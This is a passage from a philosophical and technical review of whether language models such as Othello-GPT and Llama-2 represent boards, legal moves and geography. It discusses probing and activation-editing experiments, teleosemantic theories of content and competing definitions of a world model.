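Othello-GPT also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to mark the flipped squares and scored it by F1, which combines the share of marked squares that had flipped with the share of flipped squares that the probe marked. They chose F1 because few squares flip on each move, so a probe that marked nothing would still have high accuracy. The score reached 94.8 out of 100 by layer 3 and peaked at 97.1 at layer 5.

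They then picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction from the activations, to test whether the network would predict moves for a board on which the disc had not flipped. The average error fell by 71%, from 1.686 to 0.486. This effect is clear but weaker than that of the edits to ownership, which removed about 96% of the error.

This edit might work even if the network never uses "flipped" itself, because a probe trained to find flipped discs will probably pick up some of the "theirs" direction. When white flips a black disc, the disc becomes white and black moves next, so a disc that has just flipped is always "theirs" to the player about to move. Had it not flipped, it would be "mine". Subtracting the probe's direction would then push the disc towards "mine", with a weaker effect than editing ownership directly. Repeating the edit without the component along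 the ownership direction would show how much of the effect remains.

The activations contain some information about which discs flipped on the last move that can't be inferred from who currently owns each disc. Most of the opponent's discs did not flip on that move, so a probe that read only ownership would mark far too many squares to reach an F1 of 97.

The rules of Othello support treating "flipped" as a step in computing the board rather than as a content in its own right, at least as far as the next move goes. Once the current board and the player to move are fixed, the legal moves don't depend on which discs flipped last. Information about flips can therefore help the network predict correctly only by helping it work out which player owns each disc.

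Cao and colleagues show that flips change the model's board representation. They continued each of 1,000 positions once with a move that flipped exactly one disc, and once with another legal move that neither flipped that disc nor lay on any line through it. After the sixth layer, the board probe's log-odds for "mine" against "theirs" on that square differed by 14.0 on average between the two continuations, which corresponds to a more than millionfold difference in the odds. They also cite earlier work that found a neuron in an early layer that fires after a flanking move and updates the board representation.

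Information about flips may also be useful at later positions. A disc belongs to whoever made the most recent move that placed or flipped it. If the activation at each move marks the discs that the move flipped, an attention head at a later position could in principle find the latest move that placed or flipped a disc and copy its player, without following the disc's whole history. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer cannot update the board one move at a time, since this would take about as many layers as the game has moves. They consider the "flipped" direction unexpected and a hint about how the rest of the board computation works. One could test whether later positions use the flips by removing a flip from the activation at an earlier move and checking whether the board decoded at later moves changes.

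An intermediate step in a computation can still represent something. In long multiplication, a carried digit stands for a number, and it can be wrong even when the digits around it are right. The "flipped" feature could likewise be wrong on its own. It passes the information test, but the edit doesn't yet show that the network uses it separately from ownership.

### The same moves on different boards

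The sequence of moves played determines the board, and the board together with the player to move determines the legal moves. Neither step can be reversed, because different sequences can lead to the same board and different boards can allow the same legal moves.

Both cases occur within three moves of the start. Suppose black begins with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4:

| Moves so far | Black discs | White discs | To move | Legal moves |
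|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | D4, E3, E4, E5 | D5 | White | D3, F3, F5 |
| F4 | D4, E4, E5, F4 | D5 | White | D3, F3, F5 |
| E3, F3 | D4, E3, E5 | D5, E4, F3 | Black | C5, D6, F4, G3 |
| F4, F3 | D4, E5, F4 | D5, E4, F3 | Black | C5, D6, E3, F2 |
| E3, F3, F4 | D4, E3, E4, E5, F4 | D5, F3 | White | D3, F5 |
| F4, F3, E3 | D4, E3, E4, E5, F4 | D5, F3 | White | D3, F5 |

The openings E3 and F4 give different boards with the same three legal moves. The network's state should differ between the two openings if it represents the board, but be the same if it represents only the set of legal moves. The last two rows show the same board reached by playing the same moves in two different orders. The network's state should be the same in both rows if it represents either the board or the legal moves, but differ if it represents the move history.

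The middle rows show that the two openings lead to different legal moves if white replies F3 to both. A network that had kept only the list of legal moves after the first move could not work out which moves are legal on the third. However, a transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it does not have to store the whole board in the activation at every move.

The legal-moves reading, in its simplest form, cannot explain why the linear probe gets over 99% of squares right. The probe could not do this if the activations were the same for every board with the same legal moves. The edits by Nanda and colleagues also count against this reading. For a given square, they add the same direction in many positions, and which moves become legal depends on the surrounding discs. A direction that stood for particular legal moves should favour the same moves each time.

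The network certainly represents legal moves, at least in its final activation, because it computes its output by taking weighted sums of that activation. It is harder to establish which differences between boards the network goes on to use. Li and colleagues' edits showed that a prediction usually depends only on the discs that make the move legal, although the other discs can be decoded too.

Decoding also only partly shows whether the network represents the move record. Singh and colleagues interpret neurons using probes for whether a square was just played, which the board alone does not reveal. But not everything the record determines is equally easy to decode. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on both Othello and DelFlank, then ran it on transcripts that are legal in both games. Each transcript gives one board under Othello's rules and another under DelFlank's. At the fifth layer,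 probes recovered the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67%. Longer transcripts that are legal in both games hardly ever come from DelFlank, so the network had made the board that was likely to matter easier to decode.

### Do networks group boards by their legal moves?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by giving trained networks a new task and seeing how they generalised. They trained five kinds of network on Othello games rather than using the original Othello-GPT. One was a twelve-layer transformer whose top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time.

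For the new task, they randomly labelled each board 0 or 1. They trained the network further on 100 labelled partial games, recorded its answers for other partial games, and repeated the whole procedure with 100 sets of random labels. All the games came from 210 ten-move openings that reach the same board through the same moves in different orders. Two ordinary random games would almost never reach the same board unless they contained the same moves, so with such games a network could have scored well just by registering which squares had been played.

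Because the labels are arbitrary, there is no correct answer for a board that is missing from the training sample. What matters is which boards receive the same answer. If a network generalises by board, two routes to one board should always get the same answer, and two different boards should agree only as often as chance. Vafa and colleagues turned these into two scores on which 1 is perfect:

| Transformer | Treats the same board alike | Tells different boards apart |
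|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello first | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Not trained on Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Learning Othello did not make the transformer more likely to treat two move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and it made the transformer less likely to tell different boards apart. The other four kinds of network also got worse at telling different boards apart, but they got better at treating the same board alike, with one network's score rising from 0.228 to 0.632. To find out which boards the networks were confusing, Vafa and colleagues split the score for telling boards apart by whether the boards had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 when they did and 0.625 when they did not. All five kinds of network scored lower on boards with the same legal moves. They conclude that the networks are biased towards the set of legal next moves rather than the board, and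 may rely on "coarsened state representations".

They also trained networks further to output the full board. The predicted boards often contained errors but frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. In the disc-edit tests, the unedited network's predictions had about 2.7 errors on average when compared with the legal moves on a board with one disc changed. If those cases are typical, random errors would usually have changed the legal moves, so the networks seem to be more accurate about the discs that matter for the next move.

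This is good evidence that legal moves affect what such networks learn easily, but weak evidence that their states represent legal moves instead of boards. A network that treated all boards with the same legal moves as one board would give them the same answer every time and score 0, far below 0.458. Boards with the same legal moves also tend to resemble each other in other ways, so a network that gave similar boards similar answers could produce the same gap. For example, the openings E3 and F4 differ on just two squares and have the same player to move and the same number of discs. Vafa and colleagues drew pairs at random within each group and did not match them for similarity. Running the comparison on untrained networks, or on pairs matched for the number of squares they share, would help test whether similarity explains the gap.

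However, in other experiments they trained the same networks to predict simple facts about the board that the list of legal moves doesn't determine, such as whether there are more black discs or more white ones. The transformer trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. On whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Learning to predict legal moves had therefore given the network information about the rest of the board in a form it could reuse.

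Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better scores on the random-label task also transfer better to these board facts. They combine the two scores into the ratio

$$\frac{\text{treats the same board alike}}{1 - \text{tells different boards apart}}$$

and report correlations with transfer of up to 0.97, without giving their signs. Recomputing the three correlations for accuracy from their published scores, with all ten trained and untrained networks, gives almost the same sizes but negative signs: the higher the ratio, the worse the transfer. Much of this comes from one untrained recurrent network with an extreme ratio. The random-label scores may still measure something real, but these correlations are no reason to trust them as a guide to whether a network has learned the board.

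### Correct moves before a correct board

In Singh and colleagues' summary, Othello-GPT first updates the board, then uses it to predict legal moves. If so, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the board or the legal moves could be read from an earlier layer. For the board, they looked for the first layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right. For the moves, they applied the network's final output weights to each layer's activation and looked for the first layer at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

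The standards they used could explain part of this. If a probe gets each square right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 right in only about 53% of positions, while late in the game there may be only a few legal moves to get right. Nanda and colleagues tried counting the board as correct once 90% of its squares were right, or once the squares that make the legal moves playable were right, but the moves still came first in many end games.

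Their main explanation is that the network has a simpler way to find legal moves late in the game. As the board fills, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move. If only four squares are empty and all four are legal, knowing which squares are empty is enough, and this information is available after the first attention heads. The network might combine this with other simple features, such as whether a square is on the border or has the current player's discs around it.

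The board still affects the output. In 1,000 positions after move 30, edits to the board reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112, so the predictions matched the edited board exactly in at least 94% of cases. Changing a disc's owner leaves the same squares empty, so a mechanism that relied only on empty squares would not respond to that edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits (sets of components that carry out a computation) and that more than one contributes to the same prediction.

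They also suggest that the network may refine its answer from layer to layer, using rough rules in the early layers and making corrections based on the board in later ones. Their figures for all stages of the game fit this well. The most probable move is legal 78.5% of the time after the first layer, 95.1% after the fifth and 99.9% after the eighth. The decoded board improves over the same layers, so even outside end games the layers don't divide strictly into a board stage and a move stage.

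The board probe also becomes less accurate near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues leave two explanations open. The network may not compute the full board at that stage because doing so is no longer necessary, or it may use a simpler method because it cannot compute the board reliably.

In end games, editing the network's board representation can change the moves it predicts, but an unedited network might predict the same moves without using that representation. Removing the board information in end games would test this. Another useful experiment would edit the representation only in the layers after the correct moves have appeared. If the predictions changed, the later layers would have to be recomputing them from the board rather than passing on an earlier answer.

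### Tests that would separate the candidates

The network might identify a disc's owner by who plays next or by odd and even positions in the list of moves. Cao and colleagues determine the turn by replaying each game instead of counting moves, and a linear probe trained on the resulting labels reaches 99.4% accuracy. Labels based on the real turn therefore fit well overall, but this result does not compare them with odd-and-even labels on positions after a pass.

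| Candidate contents | Case that would separate them | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty / not yet played | A centre square, or a square whose disc has been removed | Not in Othello-GPT; networks trained on a game with removals track empty squares |
| Just flipped / belongs to the opponent | An opponent's disc that did not flip on the last move; an edit to "flipped" that leaves ownership alone | Decoding separates them; the edit is untested |
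| Move history / board | One board reached in two orders, such as E3, F3, F4 and F4, F3, E3 | In new networks given random labels, where training on Othello made four of the five kinds, but not the transformer, treat such routes more alike; not on Othello-GPT's activations |
| Board / legal moves | Different boards with the same legal moves, such as those after E3 and F4 | Decoding rules out legal moves alone; new networks partly group such boards, but the pairs were not matched for similarity |
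| Board / simpler rule based on empty squares, in end games | Late positions with the board information removed | Edits to the board change the moves; removal is untested |
| Owner by next player / by odd and even positions | Positions after a pass | No direct comparison |

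## What training selects and what counts as success

Probes and edits cannot always determine which of several candidate contents a network represents, because some candidates predict the same results in every experiment on the network. Theories based on function also use facts from outside the network, namely what counts as success for it and how training shaped it.

### Cheap correspondences and exploited ones

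In a structural correspondence, relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside, as distances on a road map mirror distances on the ground. Such mappings are easy to find. Someone could number fifty arbitrary activations from 1 to 50 and assign them to fifty cities in order from south to north. "Has a higher number than" would then mirror "is further north than", even though nobody had measured anything. Gurnee and Tegmark's result is harder to obtain, because their probes had to predict the positions of places they were not trained on. But between the equator and the Arctic Circle, a direction that follows latitude also follows the length of the midsummer day, and perhaps how people write about places.

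Williams therefore argues that a structural correspondence grounds content only if the system exploits it. Drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, he says this requires that the relations among the system's internal states affect its processing, and that its success depend on how well those relations match the ones outside. A standard example is the rat's hippocampus, where each place cell is most active in one location and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these links between cells to find a short route to a goal before the rat sets off. The route is good to the extent that the links match the layout.

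Williams illustrates each requirement with a hypothetical case that fails it. In the first, neurons differ slightly in colour and their shades happen to mirror something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. In the second, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the brain uses the distances between its patterns, the asteroids don't help explain why the frog catches flies.

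The Othello edits come close to meeting both requirements. The predicted probability of a move depends on the discs in a line, so the network combines the states of several squares according to which squares are neighbours. When experimenters edit the activations to flip one disc, the internal board matches the real one less closely, and the network begins to predict moves that are illegal in the actual game.

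The evidence for language models is weaker. Williams relies on an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that a model gets from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a vector in certain layers. When they added the same vector while the model processed other countries, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Often it only raised the capital's rank among the possible answers, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Williams admits that he is speculating when he extends this result. A vector that works like the instruction "give the capital" does not show that the model compares the positions of two activations. Chen and colleagues moved one city at a time, so their edits also don't show whether a model ever computes with the distance or direction between two places.

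### Warsaw and Kraków

Whether a language model succeeds depends on its task, which can reasonably be described in more than one way. Suppose a model completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Williams imagines that Poland then moves its capital to Kraków and that the news spreads slowly. Without retraining, the model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to predict the next word, because most people go on writing "Warsaw".

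Williams chooses between these descriptions by asking which outcomes stabilised the behaviour in the past. Following Shea, he allows for three stabilising processes: natural selection, a behaviour's contribution to the survival of the individual system, and learning from feedback. Frogs kept snapping at small dark moving things because those things were usually flies, or at least nutritious, so a frog succeeds when it catches a fly and fails when it catches a pellet.

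For language models, the stabilising process is training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Many developers then fine-tune the model with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the model towards answers that this network scores highly.

These stages can reward different predictions. Suppose that people who write "the capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" eight times out of ten and with "Sydney" twice. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of $p$ and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss in pre-training is

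$$-0.8 \log p - 0.2 \log (1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p = 0.8$, so a model that is almost certain of the truth has a higher loss:

| Prediction | Average loss on the text | Chance of a true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% Canberra, 20% Sydney | 0.50 | 80% |
| 99% Canberra, 1% Sydney | 0.93 | 99% |

Pre-training would push the confident model back towards 80%, while fine-tuning that rewarded correct answers would push it the other way. Williams concludes that a model that has only been pre-trained has the task of producing probable text, while a model fine-tuned on human feedback can have the task of giving true answers.

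Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes to the base versions of Llama-2, which had been through pre-training only, and did not train the models themselves. Williams mistakenly says they trained the models on text about dates and locations. On his own account, that would matter a good deal, because such training might have given the models a more geographic task. Without it, he would count their task as simply predicting text.

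Some states inside these models may still represent something other than word statistics. A model might work out where places really are as a step towards predicting what people write about them. Williams gives the example of a passage in the style of someone who is bad at geography. The model could perform the same prediction task by starting from the actual capital and adjusting away from it, or by relying directly on statistical links between country and city names.

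### Fitting the map or fitting the words

Williams proposes an experiment to tell these possibilities apart, using cases where geography and word statistics diverge. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos". An experimenter could adjust the activations at one layer to fit the real relations more closely, separately adjust them to fit the word statistics more closely, and compare how much each change improves performance. Performance means predicting text, true or false, for a pre-trained model, and answering accurately for a model fine-tuned on human feedback. If the model exploits the correspondence with the real world, fitting the real relations should bring the larger improvement at one or more layers.

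Williams criticises Chen and colleagues' edits on two counts. They scored answers against the true country, although their models had no training on human feedback and should have been scored on how probable their answers were. They also changed only the fit to real coordinates, never the fit to word statistics. The missing comparison seems the more serious problem, because without it the results cannot show which structure the model was using. The two ways of scoring would seldom disagree, since people who write which country a city is in usually get it right.

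The proposed experiment would be hard to run fairly. Degrees of latitude and rates of co-occurrence have no common unit, so the experimenter would need another way to make the two adjustments equally large, such as matching their size in activation space. The later layers of a trained network are also fitted to the activations they normally receive, including their flaws, so even an adjustment towards the structure that the network exploits could make its predictions worse. Williams adds that weakening the exploited correspondence should harm predictions more than weakening the other, and testing this may give clearer results.

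Dates would be a good place to try it, because Karkada and colleagues found kinks at the two world wars in the curve formed by word embeddings of years. If a language model has similar kinks, an experimenter could straighten them to fit real time or exaggerate them to fit the word counts. The experimenter could then check which change helps the model predict text that depends on the interval between two years, such as a person's age at death.

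### Can training on text select for facts?

Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends partly on its history. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use such theories to argue that language models can represent things beyond language without having cameras or bodies. The journal version (2026) requires that a state stand in an appropriate causal and informational relation to the world, and that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information.

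Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text can supply the causal relation because the people who wrote it were in contact with the world. Most people know of enriched uranium only through a chain of other people, and in their view a language model adds one more link. Williams sees a significant hurdle here, since people often write about things that are absent, fictional or false. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that language models differ substantially from animals because they depend entirely on other people's reports.

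Coelho Mollo and Millière argue mainly from fine-tuning. If the feedback favours accurate answers, fine-tuning retains states that help the model answer accurately, because of the information those states carry about the world. They argue more tentatively that pre-training can also select states in this way in domains with strict rules, such as board games. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that training gives language models functions directed at things in the world. He objects that it would be odd if a "relatively marginal procedure" such as fine-tuning made the difference between having content and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that pre-training may explain why the output is impressive, but that whether the states have content is a separate question, since many simple animals have internal states with content and do nothing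 very impressive.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applies the same kind of theory but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that states in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning makes them represent instead the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of answers.

Pre-training selects only for a good fit to text, but this does not show that a language model's internal states represent only text. Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet nobody thinks that a frog's visual state represents its expected number of offspring. The state represents something close to whatever had to be present for snapping to benefit the frog. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue similarly in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that some internal grasp of physics would help a language model predict the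 words of a physics textbook.

"Co-occurrence statistics" is also ambiguous. It can mean a record of which words appear near each other, which is roughly what a static word embedding contains, or it can mean the probabilities of what comes next after every possible passage. Pre-training rewards a model for matching these probabilities, and it is hard to see how a model could do this for sentences nobody has written before without tracking some of the facts that writers respond to.

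Goldstein and Levinstein think that training resembles natural selection closely enough for teleosemantics to apply. Weights that reduce the loss persist, much as traits that increase fitness do. Mutations are random and weight updates are not, but they argue that this makes no difference, because both processes set a goal and a standard for pursuing it normally. They also argue that language models meet five requirements from theories of representation: carrying information, causing behaviour, supporting recognisable reasoning, mirroring structure and having been selected. Their evidence includes Othello-GPT and the maps from Llama-2. This supports the view that the models represent something about the world, but it does not determine exactly what they represent when several candidates meet all the requirements. Goldstein and Levinstein leave that question open.

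### Borrowed from the raters

The claim that fine-tuning selects for human beliefs is harder to dismiss. A rater who has not heard about Kraków will reward "Warsaw", so when beliefs and facts come apart, the reward follows the beliefs. Two of Williams's examples are enough to separate all three candidates:

| Case | The actual capital | What a careful rater believes | City named most often with the country |
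|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, before news of the move spreads | Kraków | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| Australia | Canberra | Canberra | Probably Sydney |

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that the selection history of language models is connected to the world through human raters, and that their causal link to things also runs through text, whereas teleosemantics requires direct contact. According to Cojocariu, the theory became credible through its application to animals that evolution selected for functions such as feeding and fleeing, and it loses its explanatory force when applied to systems selected for adequate language. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that truths about the world reach language models only through the people who supply text and feedback, who can easily distort those truths.

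Borrowed selection does not seem to be a problem in itself. Breeders select pointers by how well the dogs indicate birds, and a pointer's visual state can still represent a bird. But the dog sees the bird, whereas a language model only receives text about Warsaw. Cojocariu's objection therefore depends mainly on the model's lack of contact with the city itself, and the dispute is again about whether other people's reports are enough.

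Feedback also doesn't always depend on a rater's beliefs. For example, developers can reward a model for writing a program that passes a set of tests. The base versions of Llama-2 had neither kind of feedback, so disputes about fine-tuning don't settle what Gurnee and Tegmark found, though they matter more for chatbots.

### One history, two contents

Teleosemanticists who agree about a state's history can still disagree about its content. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Karen Neander's view that the toad's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, because evolution selected the state for responding to such things. Williams, following Shea, says the frog's task is to catch flies or nutritious objects, because catching them made the response worth keeping. Shea's account ties the state's content to that benefit.

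This choice makes little difference for a frog in its pond, but it matters a great deal for a network that receives only text. If a state's content depends on what triggers it, the natural candidates are patterns of words in Llama-2 and patterns of moves in Othello-GPT. If content depends on the benefit the state brings, it can include whatever explains why the state improved predictions. For Llama-2, this could be a place's location, the words people use about it, or some mixture. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of such systems may not match human concepts at all. Barenholtz's separate direction for "further north in its country" is a possible example.

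The two accounts also disagree on a question that probing left open in Othello. Suppose the network assigns discs to players by odd and even positions in the move list, and so labels every disc wrongly after a pass. If content depends on what the network's internal state responds to, the state represents the odd-and-even property and is still correct after a pass. If content depends on what makes the state useful, the state represents which discs belong to the next player, because the legal moves depend on that, and it is mistaken after a pass.

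### What Othello training rewards

Othello-GPT had no fine-tuning, but its pre-training differed from Llama-2's because the program that generated its random games had to track the board to find the legal moves. If $n$ moves are legal, each follows with probability $1/n$, and no other move ever follows. "Warsaw" can remain the most probable word after Warsaw has stopped being the capital, but a probable move in these games is always legal, so Williams's two standards of success coincide.

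If a state's content depends on why it improves predictions, there is reason to think it represents the board rather than the sequence of moves. A state that tracks whether the player to move has a disc on E6 improves predictions because a disc there makes certain moves legal. Vast numbers of move sequences produce that state, and they share this fact about the board. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite an experiment in which Li and colleagues left out of training all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The network did equally well on those games. Training cannot have selected a state for its response to sequences that never occurred, so the state must be useful in those games because of something they share with the games in the training data.

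Training rewards the network for distinguishing two boards only if the difference affects which moves can follow, immediately or later. No move can follow a full board, so training doesn't reward the network for distinguishing a win for black from a win for white on a full board. The reward for tracking who owns each disc shrinks towards the end of a game, which could explain why the board probe becomes less accurate there.

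Appealing to the causes of the training data also has the awkward consequence that identical networks could represent different things. Suppose the program that generated the games checks whether a square is empty before allowing a move there. A different program could check the four centre squares and a list of squares already played. With the same random choices, both programs would produce the same games, and training on them would produce the same network. Yet the network's state would represent "empty" in one case and "not yet played" in the other. It is hard to believe that content depends on a line of code that left no trace in the training data. A teleosemanticist could reply that the content is indeterminate between the two descriptions if no difference between them affected training.

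Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained language model whose random weights happen to match those of a trained one. They accept the equally surprising consequence that its states would represent nothing, even though it would give the same outputs, because no selection had given those states a function. A copy of Othello-GPT that arose in this way would give the same results as the original under every probe and edit. This counts against the theory for anyone who wants what a network represents to help predict what it will do. The theory's defenders instead use a network's history to set a standard for whether its outputs are correct or mistaken.

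### Is the game a world?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that networks trained on Othello represent the game environment, but they doubt how far the case generalises. They write that the rules of Othello are "essentially a kind of language" in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. On this description, the board in Othello-GPT is like the number of open brackets in a network that predicts computer code. That number is part of the text's structure, although no token gives it.

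Williams discusses a thought experiment by Bender and Koller in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages, and begins to reply in place of one of them. The octopus may answer a message about coconuts sensibly, but it has no experience of coconuts and cannot connect the word with them. Bender and Koller conclude that it does not understand what the messages mean.

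If the islanders played Othello over the cable instead, an octopus that had learned to track the position would lack nothing that matters to the game. The rules and the moves fully determine the position, and the physical discs only help the players keep track of it. Lyon's location, by contrast, does not depend on what anyone writes about it. Whether or not an abstract game counts as a world, text can supply everything there is to an Othello position but not everything there is to a city. Success in Othello is therefore weak evidence that training on text gives a model content about places.

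### Content in the hands of an interpreter

One could also deny that the network's states represent anything by themselves. A city map represents streets because people use it to find their way, and scientific models represent their targets when scientists use them to draw conclusions about those targets. On this view, Othello-GPT's activations represent a board only when a researcher uses them that way, with the probe serving as the map's legend. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann similarly says that meaning enters the system from outside, through the people who write the training text, choose the targets and interpret the outputs. He adds that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This is not an objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, because they do not claim that language models understand anything.

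The interpreter-relative view explains well why so much depends on the researcher's labels. A researcher can read the same activations in terms of black and white or of "mine" and "theirs", just as one can read distances on a map in miles or kilometres. But the view attributes content to a great many things. With a probe as the legend, the GloVe word vectors also become a crude map of the world. The view therefore does not distinguish a network that uses its map from a table of numbers that does nothing. Editing the activations does reveal the difference, because Othello-GPT's predictions follow the altered board whether or not anyone interprets the activations. On Harding's intermediate position, the investigator chooses the task but not whether the network uses the information for it.

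### What a mistake would look like

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks must explain how error is possible. In Othello-GPT, Harding's test starts from an illegal move and a wrongly decoded disc. The most convincing case would be a move that is illegal on the real board but legal on the decoded one. On its own, a wrongly decoded disc could be the probe's mistake, and an illegal move could come from a fault in the network's last layers. If the illegal move fit the wrongly decoded board, the most likely explanation would be that the network represented the board incorrectly and chose a move that was legal on the board it represented.

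Edits can put the network in a mistaken state that leads to the matching mistake in its output, but they do not show whether its ordinary mistakes arise this way.

Ordinary mistakes are rare, but a test would need only a modest number of games. The top move is legal 99.9% of the time, so 1,000 games of about sixty moves should contain roughly sixty illegal predictions. A few of these would be legal on the decoded board by luck. Changing one disc alters the legality of about two squares, so it makes perhaps one illegal square legal. A typical position has around twenty empty squares where a move is illegal, so a random error about one disc would make a given illegal move look legal about one time in twenty. If half of the illegal predictions were legal on the decoded board, luck would be a poor explanation. Correcting the disc in the activations would then show whether the error caused the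 illegal move.

The boards that Vafa and colleagues' networks wrote out are a harder case, because their errors often left the legal moves unchanged. If the networks' states already contained those errors, training on move prediction would have done little to remove them. It is then unclear whether the states had the function of tracking the affected discs, and so whether they misrepresented anything.

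For places, a matching error would occur if the map decoded from a model put a town in the wrong country and the model's answer gave the same wrong country. Chen and colleagues' edits give little evidence of such errors in GPT-Neo, since correcting the decoded position barely improved its answers.

Popular misconceptions would make a better test, because they separate what is true from what people write. Rome lies slightly further north than New York, though people often suppose the opposite. Suppose most writers would complete "Compared with New York, Rome lies further" with "south", and a pre-trained model does too. On Williams's account this output is a success, because it is the probable continuation. If the decoded latitude also places Rome south of New York, the state misrepresents Rome's location but may correctly represent what people write. If the decoded latitude places Rome to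 the north, and edits show that the model uses it, then the model tracks the real location and adjusts its prediction to what people are likely to say, as in Williams's example of the writer who is bad at geography.

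## From decoded variables to a world model

Even if Othello-GPT represents who owns each disc and Llama-2 represents latitude and longitude, that doesn't settle whether either network has a world model. A photograph of an Othello board records all 64 squares, but someone who didn't know the rules couldn't learn from it which moves are legal or how a move would change the board.

### What the definitions add

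Li and colleagues contrast two hypotheses. A network might memorise surface statistics, such as which moves tend to follow which, or it might rely on internal representations of the process that generates the games. That process includes the rules as well as the board, although their probes tested only the board. The two hypotheses overlap, because the earlier moves completely determine which moves are legal, so a full account of the statistics of Othello games would have to contain the rules in some form. The difference is then how compactly a network stores these regularities. Gurnee and Tegmark also make the distinction by compactness, contrasting a mass of correlations with "more compact, coherent, and interpretable models of the generative process".

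Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, take their definition from cognitive science. A world model, for them, is a causal abstraction of things and processes that preserves their structure. In Othello it consists of the state of each square and the rules by which the players change it. One can write the requirement as an equation. Let $r(b)$ be the internal state for board $b$, let $f(b, m)$ be the board after move $m$, and let $F$ be whatever the network does with a new move. Then

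$$r(f(b, m)) = F(r(b), m)$$

Making the move and then representing the new board should give the same result as representing the old board and then applying the internal counterpart of the move.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sets a stricter standard in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), where she describes world models as compressed models that capture causes and can be run to make predictions. She borrows a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, who ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table about the solar system contains answers only to the questions stored in it, while a map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator that includes gravity could calculate how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier.

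In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test a network by the sequences it can generate, without examining its internals. They treat a domain as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. By their definition, a network has recovered the domain if it can generate every valid sequence and no invalid ones.

| Definition | Relations among variables | Rules for change | Coherence | Use in new tasks |
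|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Implied | Part of the generating process | Not stated | Not stated |
| Yildirim and Paul | Required | Required | Follows from preserving structure | Relevant behaviour only |
| Mitchell | Required | Required, including causes | Implied | Required |
| Vafa and colleagues | Not required | Judged by valid continuations | Required | Not required, though they test it |

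Othello-GPT meets the condition on relations, since the disc edits showed that it combines the states of the squares in a line.

It is less clear whether anything in the network computes $F$. The decoded boards change from move to move as the rules dictate, so they satisfy the equation. But the network has too few layers to update the board one move at a time, so it seems to recompute much of the board at every move from the move list and partial results at earlier positions. One could test this by editing a disc, adding several more moves, and decoding the board again. The edit should persist and affect later flips if the network updates a stored board, whereas the original disc should return if it recomputes the board from the moves. Li et al. and Nanda et al. scored their edits only on the next move.

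### A bag of local rules

In 2024, a group of student researchers looked for the rules Othello-GPT uses to compute the board. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell describes one neuron they found. It responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

This is often right. If the player flipped B4 and C4 by flanking them between A4 and D4, all four discs now belong to that player, who is the opponent of whoever moves next. But the neuron's activation doesn't depend on whether the flips ran along this row. The move at A4 could have flipped discs along a column or diagonal instead, leaving B4 and C4 unchanged. The students found that the neuron sometimes pushes the model's representation of the board toward the wrong state, and that later layers correct the error. The rule also does not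 carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT adds up many such rules, each tied to a small part of the board, though they could not rule out a more compact algorithm alongside them.

Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron's activations over 6,000 games. Each tree predicts the activation through a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the state of any square, the latest move, or which discs that move flipped. Each path to a high activation gives a rule such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%.

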